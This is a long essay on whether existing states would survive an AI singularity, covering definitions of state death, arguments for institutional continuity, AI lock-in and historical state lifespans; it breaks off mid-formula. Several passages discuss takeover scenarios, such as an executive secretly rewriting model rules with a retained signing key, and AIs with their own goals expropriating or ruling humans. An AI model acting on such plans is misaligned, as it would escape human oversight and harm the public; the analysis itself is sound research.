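# Would states survive a singularity? The argument from institutional continuity and the historical record of states

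## What would count as a state dissolving?

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether today's states would last through a singularity, a period in which AI makes technical and economic change many times faster than ever before. Some expect states to survive because they have lasted through every past upheaval. Others think this upheaval would be different because people would for the first time share the world with something more capable than themselves.

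Both positions appear in one thread on the forum LessWrong, *on owning galaxies*. The author of its opening post rejects the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. Property lasts only while somebody with enough force upholds it, the author argues, and a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would have more force than any state. The author writes that what is coming "totally wipes out all existing structures". The blogger Scott Alexander replied with one scenario among many, in which companies manage to build AI that follows their instructions and governance after the singularity "grows naturally out of the pre-singularity form". Neither said what would have to happen to Brazil, say, for the other to be wrong, and that depends on what a state is.

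### States, nations and regimes

A state is a set of central institutions that makes rules for the people of a territory, takes resources from them, and backs this up with force. Scholars have never agreed on a single definition, but most stay close to the sociologist Max Weber's, in which a state successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within its territory. International law has a separate test, set out in the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. The legal and practical tests can give different results. For example, a government in exile may keep its embassies for years while being unable to collect taxes at home.

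A nation is a people who think of themselves as one political community, and it may or may not have a state. The Polish nation had none between 1795 and 1918. A regime is the set of rules by which a state is governed, and it can change while the state continues, as when Spain went from dictatorship to democracy in the late 1970s. Governments, meaning the people in office, change more often than regimes.

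Institutional continuity is the tendency of laws, offices and organisations to carry over from one period to the next, even through upheaval. It is older than the state. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro described how powerful chiefs in what is now the south-eastern United States conquered their neighbours and left the defeated chiefs in office "for the sake of continuity", because that was easier than removing them. But the defeated chiefdoms could still break away. Around 1560, one that was subject to Coosa, a large chiefdom in northern Georgia, stopped paying tribute and seceded.

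*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares two readings of how AI relates to earlier upheavals. On the first, AI is like steam engines and electricity, and institutions eventually adapt to it, though slowly. On the second, AI systems improve themselves in a feedback loop (an intelligence explosion), and wealth concentrates so fast that it destabilises political institutions. The paper takes a middle position, that AI is governable in its median effects and possibly singular in its tail risks. It also proposes tests for telling the readings apart, such as whether computing power, energy and data still limit what AI can do. These tests classify the technology, not its effect on states. A technology could count as ordinary on every test and still destroy many states, as several ordinary technologies have.

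### Particular states and the state form

People who ask whether "the state" will survive often conflate the survival of particular states, such as France or Nigeria, with the survival of the state form, meaning the state as a type of organisation.

An imaginary island in the year 1000 has four kingdoms on its coasts, covering about 40% of the land, and clans with no central ruler in the interior. Over the next century, the northern kingdom conquers the eastern one, and the southern and western kingdoms merge under a new crown. Civil war then splits the northern kingdom into three republics. The clans of the interior, tired of raids, set up two states with tax collectors and standing armies. By 1100 none of the four kingdoms exists, but the island has six states, which cover all of it. A forecast in 1000 that every kingdom would fall would have been correct, and so would a forecast that states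 would spread across the island.

The state as a form of organization lasts as long as any state still functions as one. It could even emerge stronger after every existing state had ended, if new states replaced them. A high death rate among past states is therefore evidence about the prospects of particular states, such as France or Nigeria, but very little evidence about whether the form will last. Likewise, the spread of states over five thousand years is not a reason to expect a particular state, such as Belgium, to survive.

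### Four outcomes

Four outcomes cover most of what could happen to a particular state.

*Absorption* is the loss of independence to a larger power by conquest or merger. It need not be violent. Europe had about fifteen kingdoms around 1200, of which seven were left by 1648, and most of the others were lost through marriage and inheritance.

In a *break-up*, a state splits into smaller ones, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, when fifteen states took its place, with Russia as its legal successor. Absorption and break-up are both forms of state death, and both can usually be dated.

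*Survival in name with its working changed* leaves no such date. The flag, the constitution and the ministries stay, but the institutions no longer decide much, or no longer depend on the same things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this could happen. It argues that states serve their people largely because they need them as soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers, and that even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security police. If AI could fill all these roles, a state could keep its name but lose this reason to serve its people.

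*Survival in substance* means that the same central institutions still make the rules, raise resources and command force, and still depend on the people they govern. A state can survive in this sense and still change enormously. Between 1750 and 1950, Britain's economy, franchise and daily life changed almost completely, and it lost most of Ireland, but its Parliament, courts and Treasury carried on throughout.

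Some AI scenarios are not easy to classify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among its grand challenges. If they seize only their own government, their state has changed regime, or survives in name if its new rulers no longer need anyone else. If they also take over other states, those states have been absorbed. A similar question came up in the comments on *on owning galaxies*, about a scenario in which an "Oversight Committee" of officials and business leaders ends up controlling the most advanced AI. One commenter saw the committee as a new ruling class, like the barbarian lords who replaced the Roman patricians. Alexander pointed out that in the scenario the stock market still booms and people still get rich. Both descriptions fit, and together they describe survival in name, because the old institutions all remain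 but a small committee holds the power that matters.

A larger puzzle is whether states would survive under what Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton: a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to put down any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. Those are a state's powers, so no other body would hold them in full. A democratic world republic would be one example. It would absorb every existing state but would itself be a state. Bostrom also allows for a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise stays almost invisible. Under that machine, Portugal might go on taxing, policing and holding elections much as before, and whether it survived in substance or only in name would depend on how often the machine stepped in.

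Human extinction falls outside the four. A superintelligence that killed everyone would end all states, however durable they were, along with every other human institution.

### How fast is "rapid"?

A dissolution is rapid if a state goes from working order to being absorbed, broken up or hollowed out in ten years or less. One that takes a generation is too slow to count. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how the arrival of superintelligence might settle relations between countries, gives about a 50% probability that the world will have entered one of the outcomes it describes by the end of 2031, some five years away. When asked how long a single world state would take to develop, Carneiro said hundreds of years and maybe thousands.

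The claim that one state will end within a few years is also much weaker than the claim that most states will end in the same few years. Many individual states have ended that quickly. The closest historical case of most states ending together may be the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century, which took about seventy years. According to the political scientist Rein Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), the conquests destroyed or incorporated nearly all the major polities then in existence.

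### One France or many?

France shows how far the answer can depend on the definition. Since 1789 it has had several monarchies, two empires and five republics. Éduscol, the French education ministry's site for teachers, quotes a count of thirteen written constitutions, more than fifteen regimes, at least four revolutions, two coups and three foreign interventions between 1789 and 1875. Regimes in that period lasted less than six years on average. Parliament and voters have amended the present constitution, which dates from 4 October 1958, more than twenty times, according to Vie publique's *Les révisions de la Constitution de 1958* (2025).

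If we identify a state with its constitution, France has been a dozen or more states. If we look at central institutions, it has been one, or perhaps two with a break in the 1790s, when the revolutionaries tore down most of the old royal administration. Napoleon created the prefects, the central government's agents in each department, in 1800, and every later regime kept them. For his statistics, Taagepera counts successive regimes on much the same territory as one polity if the gap between them is short. Territory is not a clean test either. In 1962 France lost Algeria, whose northern departments French law had treated as part of France itself, but people don't generally describe this as the break-up of the French state.

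France is hard to classify between 1940 and 1944. Germany had defeated it and occupied more than half of its territory. On 10 July 1940, according to the Sénat's history of the period, the French parliament itself gave Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers to issue a new constitution, and he began signing constitutional acts the next day. His government at Vichy had ministries, police and courts but worked under a foreign army, so the French state seems to have survived only in name.

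French law took another view. In August 1944 the Gouvernement provisoire de la République française, in its *Ordonnance du 9 août 1944 relative au rétablissement de la légalité républicaine* (1944), declared that France's form of government was and remained the Republic, that in law the Republic had never ceased to exist, and that Vichy's constitutional and legislative acts were void, though many of Vichy's ordinary laws stayed in force. Following this fiction, the highest administrative court reasoned for decades that the gravest acts of Vichy were not the acts of the true France. Only in 2002, in the case of the former official Maurice Papon, did it order the state to pay half of the damages for his part in deporting Jews. Legal continuity is therefore partly a claim that governments make, and they have motives for asserting or denying it. It is much safer to forecast that states will "legally"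 survive a singularity than that they will still govern.

### Continuity of what?

Alexander argues for institutional continuity on the grounds that offices, laws and money carry over because the people who hold them want them to, and because nobody has time to replace them. But long trends can also continue, and the longest trend in political history has been the replacement of independent political units by fewer, larger ones. Carneiro estimated that about half a million autonomous units, most of them villages, existed around 1500 BC, against 193 when he spoke, and he called the movement towards a single world state irresistible. Bostrom likewise extrapolates the growth from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies to a singleton, which he thinks will more likely than not form eventually. On this reading, someone who believes in continuity should expect today's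 states to disappear.

Taagepera put numbers to the trend. Counting every microstate as equal to China would be misleading, so he used an "effective number" of polities: square each polity's share of the world's land, add up the squares, and divide one by the total. Ten equal states give ten. One state with half the land and fifty others with 1% each give about four. By this measure the world went from something close to a million polities before the first states to 24 in 1995, and the best-fitting curve is

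N = 1300 e^(−0.0019t),

where t is the year AD. N halves about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. An update, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, arrives at 3700 by area and 5000 by population. A review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gives 4616 as the book's overall projection and notes its warning that prediction is difficult.

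Extrapolating the trend of the last five millennia does lead to a single state, and so to the end of nearly all particular states, but at far below the speed in dispute. For the effective number of states to fall from 24 to one in ten years, the trend would have to run roughly 170 times faster than it has. Over the last century the trend has reversed, so extrapolating from that period alone would give more states. The effective number rose from nine in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, to 19 by 1990, and the Soviet collapse then raised it to 24. The plain count of sovereign states fell from 125 in 1820 to 54 on the eve of the First World War and has since risen above 190.

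A forecaster can rely on both kinds of continuity at once and still be wrong. In 1967 the scholar Raoul Naroll projected the growth of empires forward and found even odds of a world state by 2200. According to Taagepera, one of Naroll's starting assumptions was that there seemed no reason to expect the Soviet Union to shrink or break up. It dissolved in 1991.

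## Why might existing institutions carry states through?

Scott Alexander's case for continuity does not depend on extending a trend, as Naroll's forecast did. It is a claim about who would have to act, and how quickly, for the present order to end. He made it in his comment in the LessWrong thread about galaxies and in an earlier essay on wealth after a singularity, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* (2025). Put together, they give an argument in five steps:

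1. Companies build advanced AI inside existing states, with boards, shareholders, regulators and staff whom a court can send to prison.
2. The people who own, run and oversee these companies are mostly rich or powerful under the present order and would like to keep it.
3. Anyone who wants to replace that order needs partners, and the possible partners want different things.
4. The transition will be quick, which leaves little time to design a replacement and win support for it.
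5. The order that comes afterwards therefore grows out of the one before.

All of this assumes that AI does what its makers tell it to do. If it doesn't, Alexander writes, nobody gets anything.

### AI companies inside the law

The claim that AI is developing under existing law is the easiest to check, because it is already happening. Nagar and Eaves (2026) give a small example in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* When deepfakes (AI-made fake images and videos of real people) first appeared, American social media platforms took down those reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. Nobody had designed this difference as a policy on deepfakes. It arose because the law had specific rules against copyright infringement but not against privacy violations.

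Alexander expects something similar for the rules that AI companies write for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. He guesses that these documents will keep reading like instructions to a good remote worker: serve the users, obey national law, don't embarrass the company, and defer to a board that can change the rules in some circumstances. He expects governments to get a place on that board once they grasp the national security implications. A chief executive who wanted to add "obey me" would have to do so openly, and the safety staff, the shareholders and the government would all object. In the essay he goes further, suggesting that a government might require AI to obey it over the parent company.

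Doing it secretly looks hard too. The executive would have to replace the team that shapes the models' behaviour with loyal and extremely competent people, since a mistake could ruin the plan and destroy the world. The new team would then spend months changing every important model without anyone alerting the government. One critic in the thread answered that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyalists. Alexander replied that Stalin could have most of his accusers killed, whereas OpenAI's last two or three safety teams had criticised its chief executive, Sam Altman, then quit and founded competitors.

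Other replies are harder to answer. A whole company could act against everyone outside it, which would give its staff less reason to blow the whistle. A patient executive could also split the plot into steps that each look harmless. For instance, the company might define its official rules as whatever document carries its digital signature, and the executive might keep a copy of the signing key and use it to publish new rules at the last moment.

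Alexander compares this to an ordinary firm, such as a car maker whose boss wants a secret off switch in every car. But the car boss would gain little, while someone with sole control of a superintelligence might gain almost everything, so the threat of prison would deter that person less. The comparison also assumes that people do the firm's work. Alexander mentions that a plotter might wait until AI systems do most of the safety work, but he thinks this requires implausible assumptions about who holds which permissions. His dismissal of this possibility is probably the weakest part of his case, because fewer people could block the plot by refusing to take part.

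### Old elites and new ones

The commenter who likened the Oversight Committee to barbarian lords objected more generally that newly powerful groups often overthrow old ones during technological transitions. Industrial capitalists, for example, displaced aristocrats, guild masters and landed gentry. In an AI transition, the newly powerful would be the executives and engineers who set the models' instructions. Most shareholders could not directly influence those instructions in the months that mattered, so their shares would keep their value only if the new rulers chose to honour them. Alexander answers that the new rulers would need help from officials and business leaders, and that money is more likely to survive the more of the existing system joins in.

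The objection may well be right about elites, but a state can outlive the elite that runs it. Britain's manufacturers gained power at the expense of the landed gentry largely through reforms that Parliament passed, but barbarian lords took over from Roman patricians as the western empire fell apart. An AI elite could gain power either through a state's existing institutions or as the state collapses.

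The shortage of time also favours a small group that already controls the most capable AI over a revolution from below, which usually takes years to organise. The small group would need much less time, and would benefit if courts and parliaments had not caught up. Another critic pointed out that if history speeds up, coups should too, and coups can end property rights.

In the essay, Alexander relies more on a balance of power than on time. Several large AI companies might hold each other in check, or many smaller institutions might run open-source models, so that nobody could assemble a majority of powerful actors to overthrow the government, just as nobody can today. Or the government might control too many AIs for a coup to succeed. In these cases, he writes, "normal democratic rules would still apply", and he finds this fairly likely. But the argument only holds while power stays divided,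 because a company or government that got far enough ahead would not need partners.

### The best institutions, or the ones that last?

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that market economies under democratic government are the best way to manage even the far future. They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy, identify the conditions each argument depends on, and ask whether those conditions would still hold after transformative AI, an industrial explosion and the settlement of space.

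On the standard view, markets gather information scattered among millions of people, allocate goods efficiently and reward innovation. Democracy pools voters' knowledge, gives leaders a reason to provide public goods, lets elites commit to sharing wealth, corrects mistakes, and helps people with different values compromise. Goldstein and Salib find that the argument from voters' knowledge gets weaker, because pooling judgements adds little once technology makes individual predictions very accurate. The argument from correcting mistakes gets stronger, because a bloodless way of removing dictators would matter more if they could live for centuries.

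The argument about commitment, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, bears most directly on whether states survive. Poor people who threaten to revolt can extract a promise of redistribution, but they know the rich may break it once the threat has passed, so they may revolt anyway. Giving them the vote makes the promise hard to withdraw. Goldstein and Salib think this could matter more if new technology puts powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach. It would matter less if AI security forces made revolt impossible. They respond that the AIs may have goals of their own and come into conflict with the rulers. That would give rulers a reason to share with the AIs, but not obviously with the citizens.

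Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real pressures in early industrial society, including downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital and power, and projected them forward to predict a crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower and political power is more widely spread. They credit institutions that responded to the pressures, with property rights and freedom of contract producing growth and elections producing the welfare state. Nobody in Marx's time could have foreseen the details, such as coal miners giving way to ultrasound technicians.

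This is a good warning against projecting a pressure forward without accounting for the response to it. However, it draws on the countries where liberal institutions held. Russia had a revolution in Marx's name in 1917, and the Habsburg monarchy, also industrialising, broke up in 1918.

Goldstein and Salib concede that liberal institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically". AIs with goals of their own would need legal rights and duties, and the law would need a way to tell one AI from another. Voting is a bigger problem. AIs are easy to copy and their makers can tune their preferences, so if each AI had one vote, whoever bought the most computing power could control the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely serve a human principal, capping the AIs' combined share of votes, or limiting how fast AIs may reproduce. They think many of these rules would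 have to go into constitutions, where ordinary majorities could not change them. So even in this defence of continuity, constitutions would have to change, possibly within a few years if AI advances quickly.

Their thesis is that liberal institutions have the highest expected value for social welfare, which does not imply that those institutions will last. For example, a proof that competitive markets allocate goods efficiently is no reason to expect someone who seized power to keep those markets. They do give some arguments for durability. They expect voters who lose their jobs to AI to demand redistribution and get it, and they think that regular elections, separated powers and individual rights make it hard for any one group to dominate.

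Even these arguments are about a type of government rather than particular states. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future of self-governing planets under a loose hierarchy of federations, with markets and democracy throughout. If that future came about, they would be right even if the United States, India and Denmark had all disappeared.

### Law, contract and the fear of being next

The economist Robin Hanson also trusts institutions, specifically contract law. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those systems went on to build, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson considers law easier and safer. He wants humans and AIs to keep the peace with each other through the same institutions that each group uses internally. He especially wants strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts,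 so that older generations can save for later and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. He thinks that once such contracts are deeply entrenched, later generations should hesitate to break them for fear of undermining the contract law their own society depends on. Hanson accepts that this would not work in every scenario.

A commenter under his post imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires, and offering a lifelong subsidy to everyone alive who needs oxygen. The commenter asked on what basis ten billion humans could object, since nobody would have broken a contract. Goldstein and Salib's limits on AI voting would have to prevent outcomes like this.

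Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, wants AIs to own property. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, had already proposed letting AIs hold property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs would gain more from trade than from trying to disable each other. Their proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. But Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks humans could be safe even if they did no useful work and lived off what they owned.

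Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide up their wealth, and they would easily win a war over it. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing. He cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Those figures overstate the effect of expropriation alone, since Russia was also fighting a civil war.

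Assadi argues that AIs would reason like the other 49 states. Daniel Filan (2026) doubted this in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for his podcast on AI safety. He suggested that AIs could distinguish those who still do useful work from those who don't, in which case a working AI would have nothing to fear from the expropriation of idle humans. Assadi replied that as long as AI keeps improving, each generation can expect to become obsolete and live off its savings, so it won't want a rule that the useless lose everything. He added that even AIs that could never become obsolete might hold back, because weaker AIs could respond with something like a general strike. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could instead kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the vacated computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten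 to destroy those computers first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs could protect their own property without protecting ours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a general reply that applies to both Hanson and Assadi, though it names neither. A single AI might gain control of the world, or several AIs might build a joint successor, and then there would be no community of AIs that needed property law. If there were such a community, its members could inspect each other's minds or jointly design another AI that they all trusted. Humans could not join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Other AIs would also not see an AI that robbed humans as a thief, just as a farmer's neighbours don't see him as a thief for taking eggs from a hen.

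Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. We can easily predict that the humans there would change this arrangement, but not when or how.

Assadi has partial answers. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs may not be able to read each other reliably, and either party could hide a back door in an enforcer they built together. Humans, unlike mice, can understand a contract. Sophisticated companies such as Amazon also share a legal system with people who sell ice cream on the beach, and they don't seize the sellers' goods.

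The disagreement is over whether AIs could deny humans legal protection and trust each other not to extend the exclusion to other AIs. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who supported Hitler at first and turned against him when the regime reached members of his own congregation. But such exclusions have sometimes stayed limited to one group for a long time. The American South had a well-developed law of property for some two centuries while denying almost all of its protection to enslaved people, and white planters don't seem to have feared losing their own. Race was a visible and lasting marker of who was excluded, and being human would be an even clearer one.

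Assadi's argument also depends on AI gaining power gradually, so that it becomes entangled with human property before it can do without humans. The speed depends partly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, so AI researchers can do four times as much work on the same chips, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, and progress fizzles out. Assadi thinks *r* is about as likely as not to have been above one, the threshold for acceleration, in recent years. But he gives a software explosion only a 5–10% chance, because chips and outside data would be more or less fixed while it happened. He last edited the essay in January 2026, so these estimates may be out of date.

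Secure property might not be enough for humans. The post *dos capital* warns that AIs allowed to hold capital would earn the best returns and end up controlling all of it. Property can also stay secure when a state does not survive. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses from before British rule kept their lands until 1948, as evidence that conquerors seldom take everything. Those houses had lost their independence long before then.

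### Removing the causes of collapse

Alexander, Hanson and Assadi hope old institutions will last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could make new institutions far more durable than any in history. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and ask why governments have failed in the past.

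| Past cause of instability | Example | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion and foreign influence | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | It would take something like a world government |
| Ageing and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | AI officials don't age, and copies protect them against accidents |
| New technology that favours new values | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread | One group gets so far ahead that no invention lets another overtake it |
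| Coups and revolutions | Soldiers launch a coup or decline to stop one | Loyal AI systems take over the work of soldiers and police |

They add that AGI could preserve an institution's goals exactly. Laws and scriptures don't cover cases their writers never imagined, but a stored AI mind could answer questions about new cases for as long as the institution lasted. Computers make errors, so the institution would run each calculation several times and take the most common answer. This requires little extra hardware, because keeping the overall risk of error constant as the number of operations *w* grows only requires hardware to grow in proportion to log *w*. If some of the AIs' values drifted with experience, the institution could reset those AIs or let an unchanged copy decide.

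Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently dominant institution could last for millions of years and plausibly trillions. They are more confident about millions, because a society willing to give up growth and new technology could stop changing. They claim that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution in history has had the uncontested military and economic dominance the argument requires, and that people in a pluralist democracy would have little reason to create such an institution.

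A particular state may be protected from some of the causes in the table but not others. A government with loyal AI police and AI officials might be nearly immune to revolution and succession disputes but still vulnerable to its neighbours. The remedy for that danger is something like a world government, which would absorb nearly every existing state. A government that no longer needs human soldiers also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

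Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would speed up thinking and so could speed up wars and shifts of power, leading to a great deal of turmoil in a single year. Even rulers who only wanted to stay in power for their own lifetimes might then have to make their institutions much more stable than they otherwise would. They could do this gradually, first securing a few decades of stability and then using that time to secure more. This supports a prediction that some institutions will be rebuilt to last, but counts against relying on existing ones to survive unaided. Finnveden and his co-authors also expect misaligned systems to end up ruling the world if nobody learns to align AI.

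### Washington and Anthropic, June 2026

Events in 2026 tested the claim that AI companies answer to states. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would see top AI models before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis of these events on the law site Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

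This is good evidence for the first step of the continuity argument. An existing department used existing powers to take a leading company's best products off the market, without waiting for Congress to pass a law on AI. This worked without the models' agreement because American courts can reach Anthropic's managers, staff and bank accounts, and because the people in charge complied.

The 19-day suspension of two products is much weaker evidence about later stages, when AI systems may run most of a company, or when the department giving the order may depend on the same models to do its work. Suspending two products is easier than switching off something that hospitals, banks and the army rely on. The order also concerned models that were already on the market, whereas a takeover could begin with a model that nobody outside the lab had seen. And the more easily officials can command AI companies,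 the more a would-be dictator has to gain by capturing the officials' positions.

It also concerns only one state. Nagar and Eaves report that the United States and China together hold over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so most other governments have no leading AI company to give orders to. They compare AI with the Black Death, which killed 30–50% of Europe's people and made labour scarce. Lords in eastern Europe had the power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there, while in the west workers' position improved and feudalism weakened. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to magnify differences between institutions in the same way, with a stronger effect the faster it advances and the fewer countries control it.

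## How long is the record of states, and how long do states last?

States have existed for a little over five thousand years, and most historians think nations in the modern sense are two or three centuries old. The argument that nations are unlikely to vanish in the next ten years because they have existed for ten thousand therefore overstates the record. Ten thousand years is roughly the age of farming.

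### Farming, states and nations

People in the Near East lived in farming villages about ten thousand years ago. The first states appeared some 4,500 years later in southern Mesopotamia, now part of Iraq, where officials in cities such as Uruk recorded grain, livestock and labour on clay tablets. Egypt became a single kingdom around 3100 BC. Many archaeologists identify China's first state with Erlitou, a city near the Yellow River that flourished after about 1800 BC. More cautious archaeologists identify it with the Shang dynasty, whose surviving written records begin around 1250 BC.

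Carneiro argued that farmers went without states for so long because farming was necessary for states but not sufficient. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose manioc fields yielded more per unit of land and labour than the fields of the Inca. Yet the Kuikuru lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca empire had some ten million.

Carneiro argued that war between villages produces states only where the losers cannot leave. In Amazonia, a defeated village could clear another patch of forest and start again. On the coast of Peru, farmland lay in short river valleys with desert on both sides, so the losers had to stay and submit. Victorious villages grew into chiefdoms (the first appeared around 5000 BC, in Mesopotamia), and victorious chiefdoms grew into states. The Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates and the Valley of Mexico fit this pattern. The Maya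 lands do not, so Carneiro added that a rich food supply or surrounding neighbours could also keep the losers from leaving. This accounts for the Maya but makes the theory harder to refute, since most places have neighbours.

Nations are much younger than states. The philosopher Ernest Gellner linked their rise to industry, which needed workers who had learned a common language at school. The political scientist Benedict Anderson linked it to printed books and newspapers, which let strangers imagine themselves as one community. Both accounts put the first modern nations in the eighteenth century or later. The historian Adrian Hastings argued that England was already a nation in the Middle Ages, but that would still make nations only about a thousand years old.

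### People without states

For most of the time since Uruk, states also covered only a small part of the world. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states were small and fragile, and that people often had good reasons to avoid them, including taxes, forced labour and diseases that spread in crowds. He suspected that some city walls were there partly to keep taxpayers in. These states depended on grain because wheat, barley and rice ripen above ground at a predictable time, so tax collectors could easily see, measure and cart away the harvest. Farmers who grew roots such as cassava could leave them in the soil until the collectors had gone.

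In his view, states became dominant only around 1600. Before then, most people had no regular dealings with a tax collector or could move out of reach of one. His earlier book *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) makes a similar case about the uplands of South-East Asia, where he thought many hill peoples were descended from people who had fled the rice kingdoms in the valleys.

Scott is right about land, but his claim about people is harder to defend. In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, Luke Kemp (2025) estimates that the Roman and Han Chinese empires each had 60–70 million people at their peaks. If the world then had about 250 million people, these two states ruled roughly half of them. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, found that estimates of past population are consistent with farmland inside large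 states being able to feed three times as many people as farmland outside them.

Scott's claim is easier to defend if it is about control. Taagepera, whose counts of states go back five thousand years, defined a polity, for working purposes, as a coloured patch in a historical atlas. These patches cover whatever land a ruler claimed, including hills and marshes where nobody paid the ruler anything.

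### The hazard rate

Researchers study how long states last using survival analysis, a method developed for human lifespans. It began with a table of deaths that John Graunt published in London in 1662, according to the statistical review *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021).

Suppose a thousand states begin in the same year, and each surviving state has a 1 in 300 chance of ending in any given year. About 716 are left after one century, 513 after two, and 367 after three. The hazard rate is the chance that a surviving state ends in the next unit of time, here 1 in 300 per year. It stays constant in this example, but the share of the original thousand that ends each year falls as fewer states remain.

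In symbols, S(t) is the share of states that survive past age t, f(t) is the rate at which the original group ends at that age, and the hazard is

h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

If the hazard is a constant λ, then S(t) = e^(−λt). The mean lifespan is 1/λ, and half of the states have ended by about 0.69/λ. For the thousand imaginary states, the mean is 300 years and the median 208. The mean is higher because a few states last a very long time.

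A hazard can change with age. An adult human's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. The naked mole rat, a burrowing rodent, has an almost flat hazard, according to *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018). New companies often have a falling hazard, because the weakest fail early.

Any argument from a state's age depends on how its hazard, the chance that it ends in a given year, changes as it gets older. If the hazard falls with age, a long history is a reason to expect the state to continue. If the hazard is constant, a state that has lasted a thousand years is no safer than one founded last year. If it rises, the older state is in more danger.

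### Do states age?

Arbesman (2011) found that 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600 lasted about 220 years on average. Their hazard was constant, meaning that an empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted 20.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found a different pattern in a larger sample of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, taken from the Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset. They repeated the analysis on 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain. In both samples, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, this levelling off is why a few states lasted far longer than the rest, whereas human mortality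 keeps climbing and hardly anyone lives past 100.

Kemp, a co-author, described some of their checks in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families run out of heirs or quarrel over the succession. The researchers also used both early and late estimates where scholars disagreed about dates. They left out states after 1800 partly because many still exist and partly because they thought modern states behave differently, according to *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) in Wageningen University's magazine, Resource. The result therefore applies to pre-industrial states.

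Scheffer and his co-authors suggest several reasons states might weaken with age, including growing inequality, environmental damage and increasing complexity, but lifespans alone cannot show which of them is responsible. Kemp also cites evidence that the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before their collapses. These societies did not have states, so they are poor evidence about how states age.

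The physicist Tobias Wand offers a different explanation for the rising risk. Perhaps young states ended as often as old ones, but historians never recorded many of the short-lived ones. A kingdom that lasted fifteen years may leave no ruins or inscriptions, or scholars may classify it as a revolt. Seshat mostly has one sample per century, so a short-lived state could fall between two samples.

Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, tested this by combining a constant hazard λ_s with a chance of being recorded that grows with a state's age, 1 − e^(−λ_p t). If λ_p were 1/100, for example, a state that lasted 20 years would have an 18% chance of being in the data and one that lasted 300 years a 95% chance. The lifespans in the data should then be distributed in proportion to

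e^(−λ_s t) − e^(−(λ_s + λ_p)t),

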